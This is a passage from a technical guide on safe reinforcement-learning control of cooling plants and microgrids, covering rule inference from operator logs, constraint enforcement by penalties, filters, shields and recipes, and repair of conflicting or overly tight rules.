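More than one explanation for the lack of setpoints below 42°F can be true. A limit in the control program shows that nobody has tried 41°F, but the programmer may have had a good reason for setting that limit. If the setpoint often sits at exactly 42°F, something is probably holding it there. If values gradually become rarer towards 42°F, that suggests colder water wasn't worthwhile.

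The engineer should first ask the operator why the setpoint never goes below 42°F. She may be able to answer in a sentence, even if she has never thought to mention it. The most direct evidence would come from running the plant at 41°F for an hour at heavy load, with an operator watching, after the manufacturer has confirmed that the chiller can tolerate it. Until someone settles the question, 42°F can go into the register as a provisional limit.

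### Why the existing controller's log is weak evidence

In the calculation above, the operators made ten independent choices with some variation. An existing controller that follows fixed rules doesn't choose independently or vary in this way. Its log for one day has 288 rows, but if the setpoint comes from one line of code, they all reflect one decision that a programmer made years ago. Treating the rows as independent choices would make an engineer far too confident. Even allowing for the extra power that colder water takes, the formula would put the chance of a day without any setpoint below 42°F at one in 350,000, and the engineer would conclude that there must be a rule.

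Such a controller is also far from optimal. In the cooling trial, the agent built by Luo and colleagues used less energy than the existing controllers. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers that if a better way of running the plant is missing from the record, a constraint must forbid it. If the method had been applied to the existing controllers' logs, it could have forbidden the commands that saved energy. For example, the existing controller kept the condenser water setpoint fixed, so any energy-saving change to it would have looked like a violation.

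The log also contains little information about what other commands would do, which the method needs to decide whether they would have earned more. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, met this problem when they built models of hotel cooling units from control records. The controller opened a unit's chilled water valve when the room was hot, so open valves and hot rooms appeared together in the data. On some units, the model wrongly attributed the heat to the open valve, and on most it showed the valve having no effect. An engineer using such a model might conclude that closing the valve would have kept the room cool and saved energy, and that only a hidden rule could have stopped the controller from closing it. Ali and colleagues eventually gave up the model and trained their agent directly on recorded transitions. The agent has run only in shadow mode, where nobody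 carries out its proposals, so its effect on the hotels is still unknown.

Records of people running the plant by hand are more useful, especially if several operators worked in different ways. Comparing records from before and after a change can also help. For their obstacle test, Scobee and Sastry learned the reward from people crossing the empty room, then looked for what changed once the obstacle was there. A plant engineer could make a similar comparison around a repair. If operators used 40°F before a chiller's overhaul and never went below 42°F afterwards, habit and energy cost are unlikely explanations, unless the overhaul changed the chiller's efficiency.

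Inferring rules from human records still requires an assumption about the reward the operators were pursuing. Suppose electricity is expensive in the afternoon, so the operators make the water extra cold before noon. This lowers the bill but uses more energy in total. If the assumed reward is saving energy, skipping the early cooling would have earned more. Because the operators never skipped it, the method would infer a rule that the water must be cold by noon, and the agent would keep following that rule after the tariff changed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists known rewards and valid demonstrations as assumptions of the maximum-likelihood method, and Zhang and colleagues still list the need for a known reward as a limitation of their own method.

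### Mining formulas from labelled traces

An engineer who wants a readable rule can start from a temporal-logic formula with a number missing and use recorded traces to fill it in. For frequent chiller starts, the template might be

$$G(\text{start}\Rightarrow G_{(0,T)}\,\text{not start})$$

which forbids another start for T minutes. Suppose an operator has labelled six days. On the three she found acceptable, the shortest times between starts were 95, 110 and 130 minutes. On the three she found unacceptable, they were 25, 40 and 70 minutes. Any T above 70 and up to 95 fits all six labels, and more verdicts can narrow the range.

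The inference depends mostly on the labels. Without them, the software could only report that no two past starts were less than 25 minutes apart, and a rule based on that minimum would permit all three of the bad days.

Other templates may fit the same labels. If the bad days also had more than six starts each and the good days had fewer, "at most six starts a day" fits equally well. A day with only two starts, 30 minutes apart, would distinguish the two rules. Software can try hundreds of templates, but with only six labelled days, some will fit by chance. According to Scobee and Sastry, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2018) instead use demonstrations to calculate the probability that an agent is trying to satisfy a given specification, such as doing one thing before another. This ranks the candidates, but it can identify the right formula only if that formula is among them.

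### What an override shows

Labeling data takes operators' time, but they also produce labels during normal work when they override a controller. If the controller selects 47°F and the operator changes it to 44°F, she has rejected one value and accepted another under the same conditions. The limit probably lies between them, although she may have chosen 44°F to be safe.

The override doesn't show what made the operator act. She may have been responding to the water temperature, a noise from the compressor or a phone call from the clinic. It also doesn't show when the trouble began. People take time to notice and respond, so the command that caused the trouble may be several steps earlier in the log. Some overrides have nothing to do with a rule, for example when a technician needs a pump switched off. A menu of five or six reasons on the override screen would resolve much of this uncertainty,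 as long as choosing one takes only a few seconds.

The absence of an override is weak evidence that a command was acceptable unless someone was watching. Suppose an operator watches the screen 10% of the time and overrides 80% of the bad commands she sees, or 8% of all bad commands. If one command in ten is bad, and she never overrides a good one, a command that passes without an override still has a 9.3% chance of being bad. Software that labels every such command as acceptable will learn mostly from periods when nobody was watching. The log should record when an operator reviewed the agent's decisions, and only commands that passed without an override during those periods should count as approved.

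Planners who review a whole schedule before it runs provide better labels. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a Canadian forestry company where planners edit computer-generated schedules for log trucks by hand. The team separates repeated edits, which suggest an unwritten rule, from responses to one-off events such as a road closure. Three types of model learn which trips planners keep, and the scheduling program is then penalized for departing from the models' predictions. The team reports that combining the three satisfied the rules on new schedules at a lower extra cost than using any one alone, and reduced the planners' daily editing.

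Their definition of a feasible trip has the same weakness as the 42°F log. A trip counts as feasible if it appears in the schedules the company carried out, and as infeasible otherwise, even if no planner considered it. The models' inputs cover places, vehicles and times but not the weather, so if planners avoid a forest road after rain, the models can learn only that trucks use it less in certain periods.

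### Learning a policy instead of a rule

Much recent work uses operators' corrections to train the agent directly. In *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm learned to insert industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. An operator could hold down a button and steer the arm at any time, and did so often at first but less as the arm improved. Within three hours of real-world practice, the arm was faster than a skilled human demonstrator.

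The corrections became training data for the policy, but nobody derived a limit from them. The engineers set the force limits themselves, at 30 newtons in free space and about 5 on contact. The operators also sometimes caused failures on purpose so that the robot could learn to recover, and anyone who later read those takeovers as objections would infer the wrong rules. The system came close to learning a rule only for steps whose end was hard to define, where the operator pressed a button to mark the end and a classifier learned to recognise it from the sensors.

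*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar takeovers to train a robot to fit windows into a building. Installers know when to pull a jammed window back and how far to tilt it, but this knowledge is very hard to write down. In simulation, the robot fitted every window after three hours of training that included only 12 to 15 minutes of human supervision. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) also trains policies to comply with constraints that experts demonstrate.

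These methods can capture skill that interviews would miss, and a good policy may be enough for a robot that fits windows. They are much less useful to a plant manager who has to approve limits, because the learned behaviour is spread across the weights of a neural network. The manager can't read it, change one threshold or find out who asked for it.

### Turning habits into candidate rules

Operating data can reveal habits that nobody can put into words, or that everyone considers too obvious to mention, and analysing it takes almost none of the operators' time. But it reveals bad habits just as readily. If operators have run a second chiller every night since a breakdown ten years ago, the log will show thousands of nights of consistent behaviour, whether or not the faulty part has since been replaced, and collecting more of the same data will only make the habit look more like a rule.

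Some controllers automatically derive limits from past behaviour. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes one that looks up the most similar situations in a database of successful operation, averages the commands used in them, and keeps its own command within a "safety corridor" around that average. The corridor is a reasonable precaution when the controller's model is unreliable, but it rules out untried commands, so an agent confined to it can improve on past practice only slightly.

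Data also can't reveal rules for events that haven't happened. A log from a year without a power cut contains nothing about restarting the plant after one, so interviews and hazard analysis are still necessary.

The engineer should therefore record an inferred rule in the register as a candidate, along with the assumed reward, the number of independent decisions that support the rule, and an estimate of how much obeying it reduces performance. Someone who knows the plant can then judge example traces on both sides of the proposed limit and say whether there is a reason for it. If nobody knows of a reason, the engineer can keep the limit for now and schedule a supervised test.

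## Choosing how the agent is made to obey

Engineers can make an agent follow a rule in several ways, each of which needs the rule in a different form. For example, to enforce the 45°F limit on the supply water with a penalty, an engineer has to choose how large the penalty is for each degree beyond the limit. Filtering the agent's commands by prediction instead requires a thermometer, a prediction horizon and a model that can forecast the reading. The table shows what each method would require for this limit, with invented numbers.

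| Method | What the rule writer supplies | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | A price, such as 0.7 kWh for each degree above 45°F | Nothing about any single decision |
| Lagrangian method | A budget, such as 30 minutes a day above 45°F | The average stays within the budget, if training succeeds |
| Masking | A test on the command itself, such as a setpoint of at most 45°F | The agent never sends a forbidden command |
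| Filtering by prediction | A sensor, a limit and a horizon | The reading stays within the limit, if the predictions are right |
| Shield | A limit, a model of the plant and a fallback that always works | The plant obeys at every step, if the model and the rules are right |
| Recipe tuning | A sequence of steps, with a range for each number in it | The agent keeps to the steps and the ranges |

### Penalties in the reward

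A penalty is the easiest method to program, but, as Ramirez and colleagues object, it turns a hard requirement into a trade-off. The useful range of penalties can also be narrow. In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022) worked with Aurora, an agent that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They wrote a rule against raising the rate three times in a row, to stop Aurora from crowding out other senders. During training, a small program replaced the agent's reward with a penalty whenever the agent broke the rule.

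Penalties below 2 were too small to change the behaviour, and penalties of 10 or more kept the agent from learning its main task. With a penalty of 4.5, the share of steps that broke the rule fell from 9–11% to 0.34%, and the agent did its main task about as well as before. Training took roughly 40,000 rounds instead of 3,000. At a plant where the agent makes 288 decisions a day, 0.34% would mean about one violation a day, which may be acceptable for a preference but not for a rule that protects a compressor.

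The shape of the penalty matters too. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training agents under constraints, explains that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, usually reproduces the original limit only as its coefficient grows towards infinity. Suppose that each degree above 45°F saves 0.5 kWh in five minutes and the penalty is c times the square of the excess x. The agent gains

$$0.5x-cx^2$$

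which is largest at x = 0.25/c. With c = 1, the best choice is a quarter of a degree too warm, and a larger c shrinks the excess without removing it. A penalty proportional to the excess avoids this as long as its coefficient is above 0.5. But very large coefficients make training noisier and can leave the agent overly cautious.

Some designers also end a training run as soon as the agent breaks a rule. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, even this combination gives no hard guarantee that each decision will follow the rules.

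### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method adjusts the price during training, so nobody has to guess it. The rule writer defines a cost, such as minutes above 45°F, and a budget d for it. After each training episode, the software updates the price λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\bar c-d)\big)$$

Here c̄ is the average cost in the episode, and η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes a day and η is 0.01. If the water was too warm for 50 minutes, the weight rises by 0.2, and if it was too warm for 10 minutes, the weight falls by 0.2. A facility manager can probably say how many minutes of warm water are acceptable at the clinic, even without knowing how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth.

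However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the agent breaks the rule whenever the penalty adjusts too slowly, and that the penalty and the agent's behaviour can oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced the problem in 2020 by borrowing from PID control, the method that many local loops use to hold a temperature steady. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller for the same purpose, so far only in simulation. A team without an accurate simulator, such as the team in the cooling trial, would have to tolerate these oscillations on real chillers.

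A limit on average damage also allows individual runs to exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which, at each step, an agent either stops or takes one unit of reward along with one unit of damage. If the average damage may be at most 5, the best policy continues with probability 5/6 at each step. The average is then 5, but a sixth of the runs have no damage and about a third have more than 5. If the limit applies to every run, the best policy takes five units and stops.

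In the same way, an average of 30 minutes a day allows 29 days with no warm water and one day with 15 hours of it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter constraint, which requires the total to stay within the budget with probability 1. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another, which limits the probability of exceeding the budget. The engineer should therefore ask whether "30 minutes a day" means on average, on 95% of days or every day. The basic Lagrangian method handles only the average, so such methods fit poorly among the hard-constraint mechanisms, where *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* lists them.

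### Masking and correcting commands

If a formula can check a command before it goes out, the rule needs neither a penalty for violations nor a budget of allowed violations. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three ways to enforce such a rule. Suppose a chiller's setpoint must be between 40 and 52°F, and the agent would otherwise choose 55°F.

- *Masking*, as at the Darmstadt plant, means that the agent can't propose 55°F at all.
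- *Replacement* lets the agent propose 55°F, then substitutes a permitted value, such as the existing controller's 44°F.
- *Projection* also lets the agent propose 55°F, then substitutes the nearest permitted value, 52°F.

All three keep the forbidden command from reaching the plant, including during training. They need a rule that software can check with the data available at that moment. Software with a timer can check "don't restart chiller 2 within two hours", but it can't check "don't let the clinic get damp".

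Projection can make learning harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls the problem action aliasing. Whether the agent proposes 53°F or 70°F, the plant receives 52°F and the reward is the same, so the agent can't learn which proposal was closer to being acceptable. One remedy is to add a training penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected values.

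A safety layer that restricts an agent's commands doesn't guarantee their results. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports on heating controllers in an occupied house, where a fixed safety layer blocked every setpoint below 17°C. The paper credits the layer with ensuring that the house never dropped to unsafe temperatures. But the layer restricted only the setpoints, and the house would still have cooled down if the heating had failed on a cold night.

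### How the cooling agent filtered its actions

For the rules on sensor readings in the cooling trial, Luo and colleagues had to rely on prediction. Every five minutes, the agent went through these steps:

1. Generate up to about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy all the action constraints.
2. Have ten neural networks predict the energy use and each of the 24 constrained readings for every candidate.
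3. For each prediction, calculate the mean of the ten answers and their standard deviation, which is a measure of how much the networks disagree.
4. Discard any candidate for which the mean plus one standard deviation exceeds a limit.
5. Choose one of the remaining candidates, based on predicted energy use.

The agent needed its answer within a minute, and even a coarse grid with four values for each continuous setting would have about 10 million combinations. The software therefore built the candidates one setting at a time and dropped values as soon as they broke an action constraint. It tried more values close to the previous setpoints than far from them, and if more than 100,000 candidates were left, it kept a random sample.

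The test in step 4 is

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation, u the limit and α a safety factor, which the team set to 1. Take a limit of 45°F and a mean prediction of 44.6°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the sum is 44.9 and the agent keeps the candidate. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the sum is 45.1 and the agent discards it, although the mean is the same. For a lower limit, the agent would have to subtract the standard deviation instead.

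The final choice also takes disagreement into account. The three candidates below are invented and have only one limit to meet.

| Candidate | Highest water temperature, mean and deviation | Sum | Power, mean and deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6°F, 0.3 | 44.9 | 610 kW, 12 |
| B | 44.6°F, 0.5 | 45.1 | 600 kW, 5 |
| C | 44.0°F, 0.2 | 44.2 | 615 kW, 4 |

B would use the least power, but the filter removes it. In an ordinary decision, the agent adds the deviation to the predicted power, which gives 622 kW for A and 619 kW for C, so it chooses C. When it explores, it subtracts the deviation instead, which gives 598 kW for A and 611 kW for C, so it is more likely to choose A.

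Many other agents use a neural network that outputs an action directly. Luo and colleagues decided against this because it would have been hard to make the network's outputs satisfy so many rules without carefully tuning the trade-offs between them. With a filter, the facility manager can change a limit from 45 to 44°F, and the next decision uses the new value without retraining. But each rule has to fit within the 15 minutes that the networks predict, and the two-hour rule for chillers did not.

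### How far the filter can be trusted

The agent satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. The safety factor, α, can't be read as a probability, because the deviation measures only how much the networks disagree. The published algorithm also uses the same α for the limits and for energy, so raising it to protect the clinic would also make the agent avoid uncertain energy savings. An engineer who wants extra caution for one rule should give that rule its own factor.

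The agent's search tends to find the filter's mistakes, just as it finds gaps in the rules. If 40,000 of the 100,000 candidates would break the 45°F limit and the filter catches 99% of them, 400 remain, and many of those will look efficient.

A filter works only if its predictions depend on the proposed action. The early energy models in the trial often ignored the action, and a temperature model with the same fault would predict the same reading for every candidate action, so the filter would keep all of them or none. The team found the fault with what it called model unit tests. It took a real moment from the data, changed one setting, such as moving a 42°F chiller setpoint by half a degree, and compared the change in the prediction with the change that experts and past data suggested. It eventually combined a few dozen of these checks into the main score for deciding whether to deploy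 a new model. To get models that passed, the team cut the 176 available readings to 50 and trained only on data from days when the agent was in control.

Someone who writes a limit on a sensor can help with these tests by noting which commands should change the reading, in which direction and by roughly how much. For example, an operator can often say that running one more condenser pump should raise the flow at once but hardly affect the chilled water, and the engineer can check the model against that.

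### Shields and the need for a way back

A command can satisfy every limit for the next 15 minutes and still leave the plant in a state it cannot recover from. A shield, which sits between the agent and the plant and replaces actions that break the rules, can check for such states. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes the original design, in which engineers compute the shield in advance from the safety rules and a simplified model of the plant. The shield changes only unsafe actions. The safety guarantee holds from the start of training, even while the agent performs poorly, but the engineers need detailed knowledge of how the plant behaves.

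A shield is easiest to prove valid when the system has a state that is certainly safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two checks on a simulated car. The first, a learned safety estimate, greatly reduced violations but came with no proof. The second simulated the outcome of each proposed action and made sure that the car could still stop. It is provably valid because a stopped car is safe in that simulation.

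Power systems and cooling plants can't simply stop, because that would leave a village without electricity or a clinic without cooling. So the rule writer has to name a fallback that keeps the service running and say how long it takes to work. For a cooling plant, the fallback might be to start a second chiller, which won't help for the first half hour if that chiller has just stopped.

### A microgrid with a shield for each group of devices

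Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026), in *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, give a detailed example of such a system. A remote microgrid supplies a village that has no connection to the main power grid. The simulated one has a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators, each with a nominal output of 400 kW. The agent's task is to save fuel without wearing out the battery, under these rules:

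| Applies to | Rule |
|---|---|
| Battery | Keep the charge between 10 and 90% of the 672 kWh capacity; in an emergency it may fall to 5% |
| Each generator | Warm up for 3 minutes at 100 kW and cool down for 5 minutes at zero output |
| Each generator | Once on, run for at least 30 minutes |
| Each generator | Outside warm-up and cool-down, produce 120 to 400 kW, or up to 440 kW in an emergency |
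| Each generator | Average at most 70% of nominal power (280 kW) over the last 48 hours of operation |
| Both generators | Run generator 2 only while generator 1 is on |
| Both generators | Run both at the same percentage of nominal power, except during warm-up and cool-down |
| Whole microgrid | Match generation to demand in every minute |

The 48-hour average comes from an international standard for generator sets. The start order keeps the generators in a state that the existing rule-based controller can take over. The rule exists only for this fallback, not to reduce wear or improve safety, so an operator asked about dangers to the equipment might never mention it.

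Nekoei and colleagues assign each rule to the smallest group of devices it concerns. The battery and each generator have their own shields. A shield above the generators handles the start order and the equal sharing, and a shield for the whole microgrid handles the power balance. Each shield can be simple because it deals with only a few rules. Each also has a digital twin, a simulation of the equipment below it that the software updates from the sensors. The twin includes the lower shields, so the top shield can predict how a generator will respond to a command once the generator's shield has applied its limits.

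Each minute, the agent chooses only whether to start a generator, stop one or do neither, and how much power the battery should absorb or release. The shields work out the rest. They begin with the agent's battery command, then use wind, then fuel, and change the battery command if the total still doesn't match demand. Suppose demand is 500 kW, the wind supplies 100 kW, one generator is running and the agent's command is to charge the battery at 100 kW. The generator would have to produce 500 kW but is limited to 400 kW, so the shields cancel the charging.

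### The nine-minute recovery check

Stopping a generator is risky because nobody can reverse it at once. The generator has to cool down for five minutes and then warm up for three, so it may be unavailable at full power for eight minutes. Before passing on a start or stop command, the top shield therefore simulates the next nine minutes, assuming that it orders a generator to start in every minute after the command. It does this under two sets of conditions:

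- In the *worst case*, demand rises and wind falls as fast as they ever have in the records, and the agent drains the battery at full power. The battery and generators may use their emergency reserves.
- In the *constant case*, demand and wind stay as they are, but no device may use its reserve.

If either simulation ends in a shortage, the shield replaces the command with the closest one that prevents the shortage. A stop becomes "do nothing", or a start if that isn't enough. The worst-case simulation protects the village, and the constant-case simulation keeps the agent from relying on emergency reserves in ordinary weather. The check doesn't use weather or demand forecasts, so a bad forecast can't weaken it.

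Suppose demand is 320 kW, the wind supplies 150 kW, the battery is 12% charged and the agent commands the only running generator to stop. In the constant case, the battery would have to supply 170 kW during the cool-down and 70 kW during the warm-up, when the generator produces 100 kW. With losses, that takes nearly 3% of the battery's capacity. The charge would reach its 10% minimum before the generator was ready, so the shield keeps the generator on. At 30% charge, the same command would pass this test.

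### Results of the microgrid study

Nekoei and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 simulated minutes, or about 69 days, using a year of real demand and wind data from remote microgrids. They repeated the training with ten random seeds and tested the agents on the first ten days of each month from February to November. No agent with the full set of shields broke a rule in those 100 days.

At similar battery wear, the agent used 24% less fuel than a heuristic that reproduces a policy now in industrial use. That heuristic always keeps one generator on. Average demand exceeded average available wind by only 48 kW (320 kW against 272 kW), but a running generator has to produce at least 120 kW. The study doesn't break down the saving, but much of it probably comes from turning both generators off when the wind is strong, which is sensible only if something checks that they can be restarted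 in time. Obeying the rules was not enough to do well, since an agent that chose at random behind the same shields performed poorly.

The study also tested agents that had to learn to avoid shortages without the recovery check. An agent with a fixed penalty for shortages used more fuel than the shielded agent, wore the battery slightly more and still sometimes left the village short of power. A Lagrangian agent, with learned penalty weights for power imbalance and generator overload, avoided shortages but was more cautious and burned more fuel than the shielded agent. The 24% figure refers to the industry heuristic and doesn't measure this difference.

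Penalising the agent whenever the recovery check corrected its action made the results worse. The agent kept the generators on for longer, which reduced its chance of a penalty. The best agent trained with the recovery check but no penalty. This is a reason to be careful with the remedy for action aliasing, which also penalises proposals that need correction, although results from one microgrid aren't conclusive.

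### What the shields' guarantee depends on

Nekoei and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes accurate digital twins and correct shields. The tests barely examined either assumption. They ran in simulation, and the twins received the exact state of every simulated device, so a faulty charge sensor could not have caused a violation. The worst case comes from one year of recorded data, so the nine-minute simulation will be too optimistic if demand jumps faster than it did that year. The check also assumes that a generator starts when commanded, which real generators sometimes fail to do.

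A shield can also enforce the wrong rule perfectly. If somebody had entered a two-minute warm-up instead of three, the shield would allow some stops it should block, and the twin would not reveal the mistake because it would use the same number. The advantage over a neural network is that a generator technician can read the number and correct it.

*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) uses a single shield for a similar problem, in which a microgrid must be able to survive being cut off from the main grid. The method calculates the safe states by working backwards from that requirement, and replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Nekoei and colleagues accept that this works but argue that a single shield covering every rule is difficult to design. Their own approach duplicates the lower twins inside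 the higher ones, which could become slow with many levels, though with three levels each step took less than 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor.

A cooling plant could be divided similarly. A minimum off time would belong to one chiller's shield, and a rule requiring at least as many condenser pumps as running chillers would belong to a shield for the whole group. The clinic's temperature limit would go at the top. To prepare, the engineer can add two fields to each rule record, one for the devices the rule concerns and one for the time needed to undo the command.

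### Leaving the rules in a recipe

All of these methods need somebody to state the rules. Another option is to keep a procedure that already contains the rules and let the agent adjust only the numbers in it. Chemical plants often run batches from a recipe, a fixed series of instructions such as "start the feed pump at this rate" and "wait until the level reaches this height". Experts usually choose the numbers by trial and error. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) instead has an agent adjust them, on a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in batches.

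The reactor's recipe had three phases and 14 numbers, including how quickly to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, how strongly the temperature controller should react and when to move to the next phase. The agent filled in these numbers as the batch progressed, based on the state of the reactor, and ordinary controllers carried out each phase. For comparison, Brandner and Lucia trained other agents to control the feed and cooling water directly.

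Of 288 agents with direct control, only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the five-hour limit, and only two of those 58 broke constraints in fewer than 5% of the recorded states. The best direct-control agent still broke constraints in 1.54% of states and was slower than a recipe with fixed numbers. The best recipe-tuning agents broke no constraints in the 50 batches and finished, on average, more than an hour sooner than the fixed recipe.

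The recipe doesn't guarantee safety by itself. The rewards still included a high penalty for violations, so the result reflects the recipe and the penalty together. Fifty batches without a violation are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 6% of batches. The tests used a simulated reactor, and real-world trials were left for later.

This method has an advantage over the others when rules are unstated. If the recipe always closes the feed before the final temperature step, the agent can't reverse the order, even if nobody remembers why it matters. An operator can also read 14 numbers and object to one of them. But the agent can't discover a better order, and any bad practice in the recipe stays.

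At a cooling plant, the recipe would be the existing sequence of operations. The agent might tune the load at which a second chiller starts, within a range the manufacturer accepts, while the 15-minute timers and the interlocks stay fixed. Someone has to decide which numbers the agent may change, because the program doesn't show which constants are limits and which are guesses about efficiency. If the agent may shorten a timer that protects a motor, it can break the rule without changing any step in the sequence.

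## Finding conflicting, excessive and missing rules

Masks, filters and shields enforce whatever rules somebody enters, including bad ones. Two rules may conflict, so no action satisfies both. A rule may be tighter than the plant needs and waste energy. A rule may be missing, which leaves the agent free to do something any operator would stop.

| Fault | Symptom | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
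| Conflict | The agent finds no permitted action | Remove rules one at a time until an action appears | Add a transition, rank the rules or change a limit |
| Excess | The existing controller does what the agent may not, or breaks the agent's rules itself | Run the existing controller's log through the rules | Relax the rule with its owner |
| Missing rule | Nothing in the software; perhaps a complaint or an odd habit | Have practitioners review the agent's proposals | Write a new rule record |

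### When no action is left

At an invented plant, a chiller's setpoint is 47°F when the air turns humid. One rule caps the setpoint at 44°F in humid conditions. Another lets the agent change it by at most 1°F every five minutes. The next setpoint, a, would have to satisfy

$$a\le 44\qquad\text{and}\qquad 46\le a\le 48$$

which is impossible, so the feasible set is empty. Both rules are sensible, and they conflict only if the air turns humid while the setpoint is above 45°F. Tests on dry days would never reveal the problem.

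When a plant has dozens of rules, the engineer first has to find which ones conflict. Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, look for an *irreducibly inconsistent system*, a group of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but can be if any one of them is removed. Some optimisation programs can find such a group automatically. An engineer can also find it by elimination, using the readings and the last action from the moment of failure. The engineer removes each rule in turn and searches again for a permitted action. If there is still none, the engineer leaves the rule out. If there is one, the engineer puts the rule back.

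| Rule removed | Permitted setpoints | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint between 40 and 52°F | None | Leave out |
| At most 44°F when humid | 46 to 48°F | Put back |
| Change by at most 1°F per step | 44°F or lower | Put back |
| At least as many condenser pumps as chillers | None | Leave out |

The humid limit and the rate limit remain, so they are the rules that conflict. The same procedure would take 59 searches for the 59 action constraints in the cooling trial. The plant may have other conflicts, so the engineer has to search again after each repair.

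An empty result can have causes other than conflicting rules. In the trial, a faulty sensor could have made the agent's networks disagree so much that no candidate passed the safety margin. If so, some actions would reappear when the search was repeated with the margin set to zero. The agent's random sample of candidates could also miss a small permitted region, or the software could have a bug.

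Before the agent runs, engineers can look for conflicts by checking that the rules permit at least one action at every moment in a year of logs. But if the existing controller always kept the setpoint at 44°F, the logs contain no humid afternoon that began with the setpoint at 47°F, so this check would miss a conflict that occurs only then. Engineers should therefore also test each guard as it switches on, with the previous setpoint at the top and bottom of its range.

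### Choosing a repair

Ghosh and colleagues repair a conflict by loosening the rules in it as little as possible. If s<sub>1</sub> is the increase in the humid limit and s<sub>2</sub> the increase in the permitted change, the example needs

$$47-(1+s_2)\le 44+s_1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s_1+s_2\ge 2$$

Every way of dividing the 2°F between the two rules gives the same total, so someone has to choose one by comparing how the plant would behave under each.

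| Repair | Next three setpoints | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the humid limit to 46°F | 46, 46, 46 | The water stays 2°F too warm for as long as the air is humid |
| Allow changes of 3°F | 44, 44, 44 | The agent may make large changes in all weather |
| Lower the limit in three steps | 46, 45, 44 | The setpoint reaches 44°F ten minutes later |
| Rank the humid limit above the rate limit | 44, 44, 44 | The chiller gets one sudden change of 3°F |

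The three-step transition is probably the best choice if the clinic can tolerate ten more minutes of slightly warm water. If it can't, and the chiller can take a sudden change, ranking the humid limit first is better.

Either repair can go wrong in the programming. If the programmer simply suspends the humid limit for three steps, an energy-saving agent may stay at 47°F until the suspension ends, and then the conflict returns. The limit itself has to fall. At step k after the air turns humid, it should be

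$$u_k=\max(44,\ a_0-k)$$

where a<sub>0</sub> is the setpoint when the air turned humid. Similarly, a programmer who ranks the rate limit first might have the software ignore the humid limit whenever the two conflict. The agent could then stay at 47°F all afternoon, because the conflict would never end. The software should instead require the agent to come as close to the lower-ranked limit as the higher-ranked one allows, which gives 46, 45 and 44°F.

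The smallest numerical change that resolves a conflict can also be the wrong one. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, two cars approach a crossing. One rule forbids both cars from being in a one-metre box at the centre at the same time. Another requires the controlled car to accelerate at 1.5 to 2.5 m/s². The software could trim the box by 0.26 m in one direction and 0.07 m in the other, or lower the minimum acceleration by 0.82 m/s². It trimmed the box because the total change of 0.33 is less than 0.82, although the first number is in metres and the second is in m/s². Ghosh and colleagues consider the original box too demanding, but at a plant, software that compares changes this way might loosen a safety limit rather than a preference. Their method lets the designer give each rule a weight or forbid changes to it. Constraints that describe how the equipment behaves, such as a hot motor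 being unable to restart, must stay as they are because changing them does not change the equipment.

### Rules that are too tight

Luo and colleagues discovered conflicting rules in the cooling trial because the agent sometimes produced no action. They identified the rules responsible and worked with Trane to fix them. The limits interacted in complex ways, so the team had to ask the facility managers which ones were necessary.

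The team found overly tight rules by regularly comparing the agent's decisions with those of the existing controller. Several times, the existing controller had taken an action that the agent would also have chosen if the rules had allowed it. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that the agent and the existing controller both broke them. The team and Trane relaxed the rules in both cases. Luo and colleagues describe this as slow work that depended on close collaboration with cooling experts.

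Before the agent starts, an engineer can do much of this by checking the existing controller's log against the new rules. Suppose the supply water was above its 45°F limit in 20% of humid hours. If the clinic complained during those hours, the limit is right and the existing controller was performing poorly. If nobody complained, the limit may be too tight, the thermometer may read high, or the clinic may have given up complaining. The engineer has to ask which of these is true before relaxing the limit.

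The software can also estimate how much power each rule adds by repeating the agent's search without that rule and comparing the results. If the best action uses 610 kW with the rule and 598 kW without it, the rule adds about 12 kW at that moment. Adding up these differences over a month shows which rules to review first. The estimates are rough because the model has little or no data from beyond the rule's limit.

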